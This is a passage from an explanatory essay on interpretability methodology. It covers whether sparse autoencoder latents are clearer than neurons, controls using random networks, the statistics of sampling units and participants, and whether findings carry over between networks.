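Golimblevskaia and colleagues defend the focus on top examples for ordinary neurons, whose activations they describe as often noisy and unstructured. Focusing on top examples is a reasonable way to find a describable pattern, but it doesn't make the weaker activations any more predictable. For their own explanations, they divide the activations into 20 ranges and sample from all of them, giving extra weight to the rare strong ones. They do this for the latents of transcoders, not for the original neurons. Transcoders are auxiliary networks trained to imitate an MLP layer with only a few latents active at a time.

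## Do sparse autoencoders make explanations more general?

Because ordinary neurons in language models are hard to explain, some researchers replace them with other units. A sparse autoencoder is an auxiliary network that converts a layer's activations into new units, called latents, few of which are active at once. In one small language model, randomly drawn latents were much easier to explain than randomly drawn neurons. However, whoever trains the autoencoder decides how many latents there are to explain, and latents from networks that have learned nothing can score highly on automated tests.

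### How an autoencoder makes new units

Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (*Towards Monosemanticity*, 2023) studied a tiny language model with a single MLP layer of 512 neurons. One neuron responds to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. The researchers suspected that the cause was superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own combination of neurons. This works as long as only a few of the concepts occur at the same time.

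An autoencoder tries to recover those combinations. It takes the layer's activations x, a list of 512 numbers, and calculates an activation fᵢ for each latent. It then rebuilds the original list as well as it can:

x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

Each d is a direction, which is a list of 512 numbers with a total length of 1, and b is a constant. The latents' activations can't be negative. Training adjusts the autoencoder to minimize

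loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …)

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second penalizes the latents' total activation. The constant λ sets the balance between them.

Suppose a layer has two neurons and represents three concepts with the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). A text about the third concept produces the activations 0.6 and 0.8. The autoencoder could rebuild these from the latents for the first two concepts, with a total activation of 1.4, or from the latent for the third concept alone, with a total of 1. The penalty favours the smaller total, so each latent responds to only one concept even though each neuron responds to two.

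Making a network's own neurons sparse doesn't have the same effect. Bricken and colleagues trained networks in which only one neuron could be active at a time, and the neurons were still polysemantic. They explain this with an example of a single neuron that can only be on or off, and four equally common contexts, each followed by a different word. If the neuron is on in only one context, the network predicts the next word perfectly there but is left with three equally likely words in the other contexts, so its average loss is ¾ × ln 3 ≈ 0.82. If the neuron is on in two contexts, there are always two equally likely words, and the loss is ln 2 ≈ 0.69. Training therefore favours the polysemantic neuron. The autoencoder avoids this particular pressure because it minimizes a squared error instead of predicting words.

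### The researcher decides how many units there are

The number of neurons in a trained network is fixed, but researchers can choose how many latents an autoencoder has. Bricken and colleagues trained autoencoders with between 512 and 131,072 latents on the same 512 neurons. The smallest had one latent for base64, a way of writing computer data as letters and digits. The autoencoder with 4,096 latents had three, one responding mostly to letters, one mostly to digits, and one to base64 that encodes ordinary text. The autoencoder with 16,384 latents had many more. One of the larger autoencoders had over a hundred latents that responded mainly to the word "the" in different contexts.

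Bricken and colleagues suggest that a small autoencoder summarizes what a larger one describes in detail, so finding the "correct" number of latents may not matter much. That is reasonable for exploring a network, but the number matters when reporting the share of units that a method can explain. Suppose an autoencoder has ten latents, five of which have clear explanations. If each clear latent splits into nine equally clear ones in a larger autoencoder, while the unclear ones stay as they are, the share of clear latents rises from 50% to 90%, even though the network hasn't changed and most of the new explanations are finer versions of the old ones.

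A random sample of latents also gives rare and common ones the same weight. Typical latents in this study were active on between one token in a thousand and one in a million, so some were active a thousand times as often as others. An evaluator could instead draw a random token from ordinary text and then pick one of the latents active on it. This would estimate how often someone reading the network's activity would come across a clear latent, which could differ a lot from the share of clear latents overall.

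Bricken and colleagues excluded 460 (11%) of the 4,096 latents they studied most closely from their evaluation. Of these, 168 were never active on a sample of 100 million tokens, and the other 292 were active on fewer than one token in a million. The researchers regard the very rare latents as a by-product of training the autoencoder and report that almost none are interpretable. Excluding both groups makes sense when describing the network, but the results then apply only to the remaining 3,636 latents.

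This exclusion would have mattered far more in another autoencoder. Neel Nanda, an outside researcher who repeated the work on a different one-layer model, found no dead latents, but more than half of his latents were active on less than one token in 10,000. Almost all of these detected the same direction, and he couldn't work out what it meant. On one input, 95% of them were active together. Excluding them would remove most of the autoencoder's latents, but counting them separately would count the same failure thousands of times.

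Some latents have the opposite problem and are active nearly all the time. Sparsity limits the activity of all the latents together, so one latent can be active on every token as long as the others are mostly inactive. Colin and colleagues excluded such latents from their study of vision transformers. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, lists dead latents, duplicates, splitting and instability across random seeds among the known problems of sparse autoencoders.

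### Random latents against random neurons

Bricken and colleagues compared latents with neurons by having one author rate a random selection of both without knowing which was which. They sampled examples evenly from 11 equal intervals between zero and each unit's maximum activation, because a polysemantic neuron can look clear to someone who sees only its top examples. The rater scored 412 intervals from 162 units.

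For each unit, the rater formed an explanation from examples across the activation range and from the tokens that the unit made the network more likely to predict next. He then scored how confident he was in the explanation, how specific it was, and how well it fitted both the examples and the predicted tokens. The median neuron scored 0 out of 14, which means that he couldn't form a hypothesis about it, and the median latent interval scored 12.

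The difference is large, and the sample was random and included moderate and weak activations. But the result comes from one rater, who was an author, and one very small model. The rater saw examples from the whole range before settling on an explanation, so his scores measure how well the explanation fitted those examples, not whether it could predict new ones.

An automated test, modelled on that of Bills and colleagues, did require predictions. The language model Claude explained each unit from 49 examples, again including weak and moderate activations, and then used the explanation to predict the unit's activations on about 60 new nine-token passages. The score was the correlation between the ranks of the predicted and real activations, and latents scored significantly higher than neurons. Claude also used the explanations to judge which tokens a unit would make more likely. It was right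 74% of the time for latents and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing. The autoencoder is trained only on the layer's activations, not on their effects on the output, so this accuracy is good evidence that many latents are connected to what the network does.

Sampling the intervals evenly includes more weak activations than a list of top examples would, but far fewer than their share of all activations. If a latent's non-zero activations are exponentially distributed and its maximum is ten times their average, the lowest of the 11 intervals contains about 60% of the tokens that activate the latent and 23% of its total activation, but supplies only 9% of the ratings. Bricken and colleagues found that explanations fitted the lower intervals less well, so a rating weighted by how often each level occurs would probably be lower.

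### Weak activations and ordinary text

One closely studied latent responds to Arabic script, which makes up only 0.13% of the training text. Arabic script accounts for 98% of the tokens that activate the latent above a level of 5, but only 25% of those that barely activate it. Most of the weakest activations are therefore on other text, although Arabic is still about 190 times as common among them as chance would predict. "Arabic script" still explains the latent's overall effect well, because most of its total activation comes from Arabic text.

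The latent also wasn't active on several examples of the Arabic prefix "al-", where a different latent was active instead. An explanation can therefore correctly describe the text that activates a latent but still be too broad, because different latents are active on different parts of a subject.

Bricken and colleagues say they cherry-picked this latent and three others because a program can easily recognize the text they respond to. The correlation between each latent's activation and its program's output was 0.80 for DNA sequences, 0.74 for Arabic, 0.55 for Hebrew and 0.38 for base64. The correlations are imperfect partly because the programs are. The one for base64 also accepts other computer codes, which have their own latent, and the one for DNA rejects sequences with spaces in them. But even for these latents, a correct label leaves much of the activation unexplained. The Arabic label,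 for example, accounts for about 55% of the variance.

Random text is a harder test. At least half of the passages in Claude's prediction test were chosen to include particular activations or tokens, so Bricken and colleagues also calculated scores that weighted each passage by how common such text is. With this weighting, many of the latents' scores fell to nearly zero, while the neurons' scores changed less.

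The reason is that when a latent is rarely active, even a low rate of false alarms can make most positive predictions wrong. Suppose a latent is active on 100 of a million tokens, and its explanation correctly identifies all 100 but also wrongly predicts activity on 0.1% of the rest, or about 1,000 tokens. Only 9% of its positive predictions are then right, and the correlation is about 0.30. Bricken and colleagues consider the weighted score misleading because it rewards explanations for predicting when a latent is inactive. It is a poor way to compare rare latents with neurons that are often active. But someone who wants to predict from ordinary text whether a latent is active will face these false alarms.

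### Do the same latents appear in other networks?

Bricken and colleagues also trained a second copy of their language model from a different random start, along with a second autoencoder. For each latent in the first autoencoder, they found the latent in the second whose activations on the same text were most similar. The median correlation was 0.72 for latents and 0.46 for the two networks' neurons, matched in the same way.

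This comparison favored latents, because each latent had about 4,000 possible partners and each neuron had only 512, so latents were more likely to have a close match by chance. Matching the neurons against a random subset of 512 latents would remove this advantage. The four cherry-picked latents, with correlations between 0.85 and 0.92, also made latents look more reproducible than they typically are.

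The two networks had the same design and training text, which Bricken and colleagues call the most minimal kind of universality. They also found latents that resembled units reported in other models, including ones for base64 and for particular countries. These matches are encouraging, but they are selected examples, and nobody counted the latents without a match. Paulo and Belrose reach a more pessimistic conclusion in their 2025 paper, *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*.

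According to Barez and colleagues, by mid-2024 researchers were extracting latents from models with billions of parameters, including Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. This shows that autoencoders can be trained on large networks, but not that a randomly drawn latent from such a network is as clear as one from a one-layer model.

### Latents from networks that have learned nothing

To check how much of the latents' clarity comes from what the network has learned, researchers can repeat the analysis on a network with random weights. Comparing latents with neurons can't show this.

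Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, 2023) had earlier looked for clear directions among singular vectors, the main directions in which a weight matrix reads or writes information. They listed the tokens most closely associated with each vector and measured how similar those tokens were in meaning. In the attention layers of a small language model, most of the vectors they plotted scored no higher than those of a randomly shuffled matrix, but a small minority had high scores.

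They also introduced a way of translating directions into tokens, called the tuned lens. It raised the average score of one set of attention vectors from 0.116 to 0.167, but it also raised the average for shuffled matrices from 0.070 to 0.116, so almost all of the increase was unrelated to what the network had learned.

Bricken and colleagues similarly shuffled the weights of their language model and trained an autoencoder on the result. The human rater preferred the latents from the trained network, but the median score in Claude's prediction test was higher for the shuffled network. Many of the shuffled network's latents responded to a single token, such as "nature" or "file", which made them very easy to explain and predict. Among latents that responded to more than one token, those from the trained network scored higher, and those from the shuffled network did about as badly as neurons.

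Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested the problem in larger models, using Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained autoencoders on the trained networks, on the same networks before any training, and on copies whose weights they had replaced with random numbers of a similar size. A language model then explained 100 latents drawn at random from each autoencoder.

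They scored the explanations with fuzzing, which Paulo, Mallen and others had proposed in 2024 as an alternative that takes less compute than simulating every activation. A language model reads an explanation and some passages in which certain tokens are marked, and judges whether the marked tokens activate the latent. The score is the chance that the model ranks a correctly marked example above an incorrectly marked one.

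The scores for the trained and random networks overlapped in the largest model, but random networks scored lower in the smallest. As a control, Heap and colleagues gave the trained network a new random input every time a token occurred, so that no token had a consistent representation. Scores fell to nearly 50%, the level of guessing, so the test can detect latents that have no stable meaning. Heap and colleagues write that Bricken's automated scores had separated trained from random networks, but only the test that predicted a latent's effect on the output did so, not the one that predicted its activations.

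Random networks may produce clear latents because text already consists of sparse concepts. Suppose z lists which concepts are present, most of them absent, and the network's input is a mixture of them, x = Dz. A layer with random weights W turns this into

Wx = (WD)z

The directions have changed, but z is the same sparse list, so an autoencoder could still recover it. Real layers also contain nonlinear steps. In experiments with artificial data, Heap and colleagues found signs that random networks might make their inputs sparser. They leave open whether this matters more than the sparsity already in the inputs.

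The explanations in these results can still be correct. If a latent in a random network responds only to the word "nature", an explanation that says so predicts its activations correctly and deserves a high score. But that score doesn't show that the autoencoder has found something the network learned. If 80% of randomly drawn latents have good explanations, the method may be general across units, but many of those units could be detectors for single words.

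Heap and colleagues found a way to tell the difference. They measured how widely a latent's strongest activations are spread over different tokens, using entropy:

H = −Σ pₜ log₂ pₜ

Here pₜ is the share of the activation that falls on token t. A latent that responds to only one token has an entropy of 0, and one that responds equally to eight tokens has an entropy of 3. In trained networks, entropy rose from the early layers to the later ones, as one would expect if later latents represent more abstract ideas. In random networks, it was generally lower and didn't rise. But entropy doesn't measure meaning, since the control with random inputs had high entropy throughout.

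Heap and colleagues therefore don't claim that autoencoders find nothing of interest in trained networks. They also cite a 2024 study of networks trained on chess, in which autoencoders recovered considerably more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones. Useful chess concepts, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once, may be less rare than most words, which could explain why autoencoders recovered less from the random networks.

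Dictionary size complicates comparisons between models here too. Heap and colleagues gave every autoencoder 64 times as many latents as the layer has dimensions, so larger models got larger autoencoders. Scores rose with model size in both random and trained networks, and the researchers suspect this is because latents in a larger autoencoder are more specific and easier to recognize. The increase is therefore not evidence that larger language models are easier to understand.

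### What the latents leave out

An evaluation of latents can also miss whatever the autoencoder fails to reconstruct. Bricken and colleagues measured this by replacing the layer's real activations with the reconstruction and recording how much worse the language model became at predicting text. They compared this with the damage from setting the layer to zero:

share recovered = 1 − (damage from reconstruction / damage from zeroing)

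The autoencoder with 4,096 latents captured 79% of the layer's contribution, so even perfect explanations of every latent would leave 21% unexplained. An average over latents doesn't account for the missing 21%, because that part doesn't belong to any latent.

The 79% figure is probably too generous, because setting a layer to zero is unusually destructive and makes any reconstruction look good by comparison. In informal experiments, Bricken and colleagues reached similarly high percentages by training a new language model with a much smaller MLP layer. The share recovered also depends on the autoencoder's size and sparsity penalty. With the same penalty, an autoencoder with 131,072 latents recovered 94.5%. A stronger penalty makes fewer latents active at once but worsens the reconstruction, so a researcher could make the latents look clearer by leaving out more of the network. Researchers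 therefore have to report the share recovered alongside any score for the latents.

Even the share recovered is measured with the latents' real activations, not with activations predicted from their explanations. A stricter test would replace every latent's activation with the value predicted from its explanation and measure the effect on the model's output, as Bills and colleagues did for some neurons in GPT-2 XL. Bricken and colleagues considered this but estimated that simulating 100,000 latents on one 4,096-token text would cost between $12,500 and $25,000 at 2023 prices.

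## What would a claim of generality have to show?

Researchers who write that an interpretability method explains a network's units could mean some, most, or nearly all of them. These claims need different evidence, and a study that easily supports one may be far too small for another.

### Some, most or nearly all units

One clear case is enough to show that a method can explain some units. The researcher should test the explanation on inputs that weren't used to find it, because the best of several thousand explanations will look good partly by luck. Leavitt and Morcos add that counting selective units means little without a baseline, since a few may look selective by chance.

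To show that a method can explain most units, a researcher needs a random sample. If the method succeeded on 59 of 84 random units, or 70% (84 is the number per network that Zimmermann and colleagues used in 2023), the standard error would be √(0.70 × 0.30 / 84) = 0.05, which gives a 95% margin of about 10 points. The method would then probably work for between 60% and 80% of the network's units, which supports the claim. With fewer than 51 successes (61%), the evidence would be too weak, because a method that works for only half of the units could do that well by luck more than 5% of the time.

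Even with no failures, a sample of 84 units is barely enough to show that a method can explain nearly all units. If the method fails on a share q of the units, the chance that it explains all 84 is (1 − q)⁸⁴, which falls to 5% when q is about 3/84 ≈ 3.6%. The method could therefore explain every unit in the sample and still fail on about 250 of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units. A single failure in the sample raises the limit on q to about 5.5%, which is too high to claim that the method works for 95% of units. Claiming 99% would take about 300 random units without a failure.

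These calculations assume that the researcher knows which units the method explained, but each unit's score is a noisy estimate. Suppose a unit counts as explained if people get at least 75% of its trials right, and the researcher collects 30 answers per unit. A unit with a true score of 80% will miss the cut-off 24% of the time, and one with a true score of 70% will pass 28% of the time. If every unit in a network had a true score of 80%, the method would appear to fail on about a quarter of them with 30 answers per unit, and on about 7% with 120. So a claim about nearly all units requires many answers per unit as well as many units.

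### People, images and units

Psychologists have argued about a similar problem since 1973, when Herbert Clark described what he called the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy. Suppose an experimenter wants to know whether people recognize nouns faster than verbs, and tests many people on 20 of each. A standard test across participants estimates whether other people would respond the same way to those 40 words. It doesn't support a claim about nouns and verbs in general, because the experimenter may have happened to choose easy nouns. Clark argued that the analysis should treat the words as a sample too. *How to deal with "The language-as-fixed-effect fallacy"* (Raaijmakers et al., 1999) says that his critique had "a profound effect" on how researchers analysed such experiments.

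Interpretability experiments have the same problem with units. If every participant judges every unit, the uncertainty in the average score is roughly

variance of the average ≈ σ_u²/U + σ_p²/P + σ_r²/(U × P)

where U is the number of units and P the number of participants. The standard deviations σ_u and σ_p describe how much units differ in clarity and people in skill, and σ_r covers the remaining randomness in single answers. The table assumes values of 0.15, 0.05 and 0.4. The 0.15 comes from the 2023 pilot by Zimmermann and colleagues, and the other two are plausible guesses.

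| Units | Participants | Total answers | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 10 | 90 | 6.7 points |
| 9 | 100 | 900 | 5.2 points |
| 9 | 10,000 | 90,000 | 5.0 points |
| 90 | 10 | 900 | 2.6 points |

With nine units, adding participants cannot bring the standard error below 5 points. Spreading the same 900 answers over 90 units instead of nine halves the standard error.

Images are another source of variation. If everyone sees the same two query photographs for a unit, an easy pair will make the unit look easy. Borowski and colleagues gave different participants different photographs to avoid depending on single images, and accepted that this would make individual results more variable. *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI* recommends using more stimuli, observing that most researchers would doubt a brain-imaging study that compared five very different people with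 five others, yet many of them compare equally small sets of stimuli. The psychologist Tal Yarkoni, who co-wrote that paper, has argued more broadly that psychologists' claims often cover many more situations than their statistics do.

A test that accounts for variation across people but not across items, or the reverse, can produce many false positives. In simulations reported in Forster and Dickinson's *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, such tests exceeded the intended error rate by a factor of at least ten in extreme cases. At that rate, a test meant to give a false positive 5% of the time would give one at least half the time.

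A stricter test combines the result across people, F₁, with the result across items, F₂. In both cases, a larger F means stronger evidence of a difference:

min F′ = F₁F₂ / (F₁ + F₂)

The combined value, min F′, is always smaller than either F₁ or F₂. Schuurman's (2011) seminar slides include an effect that was significant across people and nearly significant across items, but had a combined p-value of 0.195. The same could happen to the small advantage for hand-picked units that Borowski and colleagues found when they combined both kinds of reference image. Their test across people gave F₁ = 6.14, and they report no test across units. If F₂ were also 6.14, min F′ would be 3.07 and the p-value about 0.09, so the advantage would no longer be significant.

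Researchers don't always need the stricter test. Schuurman's slides also cover the reply by Raaijmakers and colleagues that careful matching or counterbalancing greatly reduces the problem. In the 2020 experiment, this helps with the comparison between feature visualizations and natural exemplars. Participants judged the same units with both, so differences in how easy the units were largely cancel out. It doesn't help with the comparison between hand-picked and random units, because an experimenter can match the two groups by layer and branch but can't put the same unit in both.

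Modern analyses handle all the sources of variation together. Baayen, in *Statistics in Psycholinguistics*, recommends multilevel models instead of separate tests across people and items, and logistic models for answers that are either right or wrong. For hand-picked units, such a model could be

log-odds of a correct answer = β₀ + β₁ × (hand-picked) + unit + participant + photograph

Here β₁ measures the advantage of hand-picked units, and the last three terms are random effects. *Intuitive Logic Revisited* explains that a factor is random if researchers regard its levels as a sample from a larger population they want to generalize to. The model gives a realistic estimate of the uncertainty in β₁, which will be large with nine hand-picked units.

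### Showing that two groups are equally clear

Borowski and colleagues concluded that selection was a minor issue partly because the differences they found were not significant. But a difference can fail to reach significance either because it is small or because the experiment is too small to detect it. A researcher can use an equivalence test to show that two groups are practically the same.

The researcher first chooses the smallest gap that would matter, for example 5 percentage points. The groups count as equivalent only if the whole 90% confidence interval for the gap lies between −5 and +5. This is the same as running two tests, each with a 5% error rate, one to rule out an advantage of 5 points or more and one to rule out a disadvantage of that size. A small experiment has a wide interval, so it fails to show equivalence, whereas in an ordinary significance test a small experiment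 is more likely to find "no difference".

Suppose the comparison in the 2020 experiment used all 36 random units and the nine hand-picked ones, and that units vary with a standard deviation of 0.15. Counting only the variation between units, the standard error of the gap is

0.15 × √(1/9 + 1/36) ≈ 0.056

Even if both groups had scored the same, the 95% interval would have extended about 11 points in each direction, and the 90% interval about 9. Using only the nine random units from the pooling branch would have widened the 95% interval to about 14 points in each direction. The experiment therefore couldn't have passed an equivalence test with a 5-point margin.

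The value of 0.15 is probably too high for natural exemplars because of the ceiling effect. With feature visualizations, a gap of 11 points is still possible, and it would matter to anyone judging a method by its published pictures.

An experiment with a 5-point margin would need about 154 units in each group to have an 80% chance of passing if there were no gap. Experts might struggle to find that many units in one network that they would choose for an article. A 10-point margin is much more feasible because it would need only about 39 units per group, and it would still rule out gaps of the size that Zimmermann and colleagues considered important in practice.

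### Other requirements

A large, well-analysed sample can still support the wrong claim if the researcher hasn't specified which units it represents. In their second experiment, for example, Borowski and colleagues drew 80 units from every second layer of GoogLeNet. Strictly, the results apply to five of the nine layers, although there is no particular reason to expect the other four to be very different. Researchers who make a claim about "the network's units" should list the layers it covers and say how they handled dead units.

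The researcher should also choose the score, and the value that counts as success, before seeing the results. *Improving statistical reporting in psychology* gives the example of the hypothesis that stress impairs memory. The hypothesis doesn't specify the kind of stress, the measure of memory or the size of the effect, so almost any result could seem to fit. The claim that feature visualizations help people understand units is just as vague. If a researcher tried five independent scores and each had a 5% chance of producing a false success, the chance of at least one false success would be about 23%. The score should also have passed sanity checks for explanations that are too broad or too narrow, because a score chosen in advance can still be a bad one.

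An average score doesn't show whether a method explains most units or nearly all of them. A network could average 80% because every unit scores 80%, or because 60% of its units score 100% and the other 40% score 50%, which is no better than guessing. Researchers should publish the whole distribution of scores and the number of answers each score is based on.

To show how much an explanation adds, they should also report how well people or programs do without it, as the hidden-patch experiment did.

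An evaluation of any interpretability method, not only sparse autoencoders, also needs a control such as an untrained network. Leavitt and Morcos describe a 2018 study of saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered most to a network's decision. Many of the methods produced nearly identical maps after the researchers had reset all of the network's parameters or trained it on shuffled labels. Many of the maps also resembled the output of a simple edge detector, which doesn't use the network, and they looked convincing because people also pay attention to edges.

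The test inputs should cover the whole activation range, since explanations that work for photographs with the most extreme activations can fail for those with moderate activations. It makes sense to report separate scores for randomly drawn inputs and for inputs spread evenly across the range.

Finally, the researcher should test the finished method on units that nobody used to develop it. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) applies this principle to language model prompts. The paper studies methods for finding circuits, which are groups of components that carry out a task together. It uses one set of prompts to find the circuits, 100 others for validation and another 100 for the final test. It also averages three repeated measurements of each prompt into one, so that repetition doesn't make the sample look larger than it is.

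### What could carry over to another network?

A sample of units from one network can't support a claim about other networks. The position paper *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (2026) notes that most circuit analysis studies a single model, often at a single point in its training. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) treats networks as a sample from a population, each combining a design, initial parameters and a training dataset. The networks available for study, including the 835 image classifiers in the 2024 census, are not a random sample, because companies and researchers build them for their own purposes.

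The sample of networks is also often small. If a finding holds in all nine copies of a network trained from different random starts, up to 28% of further copies could still be exceptions, by the same calculation as for the 84 units.

Researchers also have to decide what it would mean for two networks to contain the "same" component. Trott proposes five ways in which components could correspond:

- They could have the same function, such as copying a word that occurred earlier in the text.
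- They could develop at the same point in training.
- They could have the same position, either in the same numbered layer or at a similar relative depth.
- They could have the same relationship to other components, for instance if each receives its input from a component of the same type.
- They could have the same geometry, meaning that they occupy similar regions or form similar shapes in the space of weights or activations.

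Trott regards a shared function as the minimum for calling two components the same, and treats other kinds of correspondence as extra information. *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (2026) gives an example of shared function without shared geometry. A tiny network learned to add two digits and keep the last digit of the result. Its outputs repeated in regular cycles, as in earlier studies of similar tasks, but it did not arrange the digits in a clean circle internally. The earlier studies' explanation of behaviour would therefore apply to this network, though their picture of internal structure would not.

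*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) uses a stricter test of shared function, in which one explicit program must correctly describe the causes and effects inside both networks. Changing a step of the program should then have the same effect as changing the corresponding part of either network.

Trott tested two of the five correspondences, timing and position, on attention heads. These are the components of a language model that determine how much each token draws on earlier ones. He looked for "1-back" heads, which attend mainly to the token immediately before the current one. For a text of n tokens, a head's score is

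R = [A(2, 1) + A(3, 2) + … + A(n, n−1)] / (n − 1)

where A(i, j) is the share of attention that token i pays to token j. A head that always looks back one token scores 1. Trott measured these scores at 16 points during training in four sizes of Pythia, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with nine random starts for each size.

Strong 1-back heads developed at about the same time in all four model sizes, after roughly 1,000 training steps, or two billion tokens. Their positions were less consistent. In the smallest model, for instance, they tended to appear in layer 3 in some copies and layer 4 in others.

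The highest 1-back score was also greater in larger models. This could partly be a selection effect. The largest of the four models has 384 heads and the smallest has 24, and the best of 384 will usually score higher than the best of 24 even if typical heads are equally good. The similar timing is harder to explain this way. However, Trott measured where the heads attend, not what they contribute to the model's predictions, so he did not establish that they have the same function.

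Rivière and Trott (2025), in *Start Making Sense(s)*, found a similar pattern for heads that help with ambiguous words. In "marinated lamb", for example, a head might attend from "lamb" to "marinated", which shows that the lamb is food. They compared nine copies of the smallest Pythia model and found that the largest changes in attention came between training steps 1,000 and 2,000 in every copy. The most attentive head, however, was in layer 3 in about half of the copies and in layer 4 in the rest. A researcher who had studied one copy could reasonably expect to find such a head in another, but not necessarily in the same layer.

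Two runs of a method such as a sparse autoencoder can also produce different units from the same network. According to *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026), high agreement between runs suggests that both have found the right units. But the runs could share the same bias, and the paper describes faithfulness to the network's actual mechanisms as probably closer than agreement to what researchers want.

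### What if only some units matter?

Someone debugging a network may not need explanations for most of its units. If a classifier mistakes wolves for dogs, understanding the twenty units responsible might be enough. Trott similarly accepts that generality across networks doesn't matter to a researcher who only wants to describe one model.

This is a reasonable objection, but it changes the claim. The researcher would then be claiming that the method explains the units that a particular behaviour depends on in a particular network. To support this, the researcher needs a measure of importance that doesn't depend on how clear the units look. They should choose the measure in advance, report every unit that qualifies, including those without a good explanation, and check that these units together account for most of the behaviour. If twenty units qualify, the researcher can test all of them,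 so the choice of units adds no sampling error.

A unit's clear meaning isn't evidence that the unit is important to the network. Leavitt and Morcos describe a well-known neuron that tracked whether a text was positive or negative. When other researchers removed it, the network's ability to detect sentiment hardly changed.

Rivière and Trott come closer to providing the required evidence. They looked for heads whose attention to the clarifying word increased as the model got better at handling ambiguous words, then tested whether disabling these heads did more damage than disabling others in the same layers. In the smallest Pythia model, it did considerably more. In the 410-million-parameter model, the extra damage was very small on average and absent in the layer that handled ambiguity best, perhaps because other heads serve the same function. Explaining the chosen heads would therefore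 account for much less of the behaviour in the larger model.

They also tested whether the heads' behaviour was as general as its description. When they changed phrases such as "friendly lamb" to "friendly sort of lamb", one of the two main heads in the smallest model still attended to "friendly", but the other attended mostly to "of", so it may simply attend to the previous token. Even a claim about a few important units therefore has to be tested on varied inputs.

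Safety work sometimes needs a stronger claim. Explaining the units behind a known fault can help to fix it, but showing that a network has no hidden harmful behaviour requires ruling out harmful units that nobody has noticed. A unit that is active only on a rare trigger would seem unimportant on ordinary inputs. To rule out such units, an inspector would need either explanations for nearly all units, with confidence that they cover rare inputs, or some other kind of evidence.

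### How the main studies compare

No study in the table combines random or complete coverage of units, ordinary inputs, an untrained or shuffled control, and several different networks. The 2024 study also tested its predictions on fresh units.

| Study | Units | Inputs | Baseline or control | Networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borowski and colleagues | 36 random and 9 hand-picked, then 80 random | extremes only | people without references, in the first experiment | 1 |
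| Zimmermann and colleagues (2021) | 18 random, from two of four branches | strongly activating photographs, partly covered | people without references | 1 |
| Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) | 84 random per network | extremes, with less extreme photographs for two networks | chance; Colin and colleagues later measured a baseline for two networks | 9 |
| Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) | all units in the chosen layers, scored by a program | extremes | chance and an untrained network | 835 |
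| Bills and colleagues (2023) | every MLP neuron | top excerpts and random text | zero correlation | 1 in full |
| Bricken and colleagues (2023) | random latents and neurons | whole activation range | ordinary neurons and a network with shuffled weights | 1 small design |
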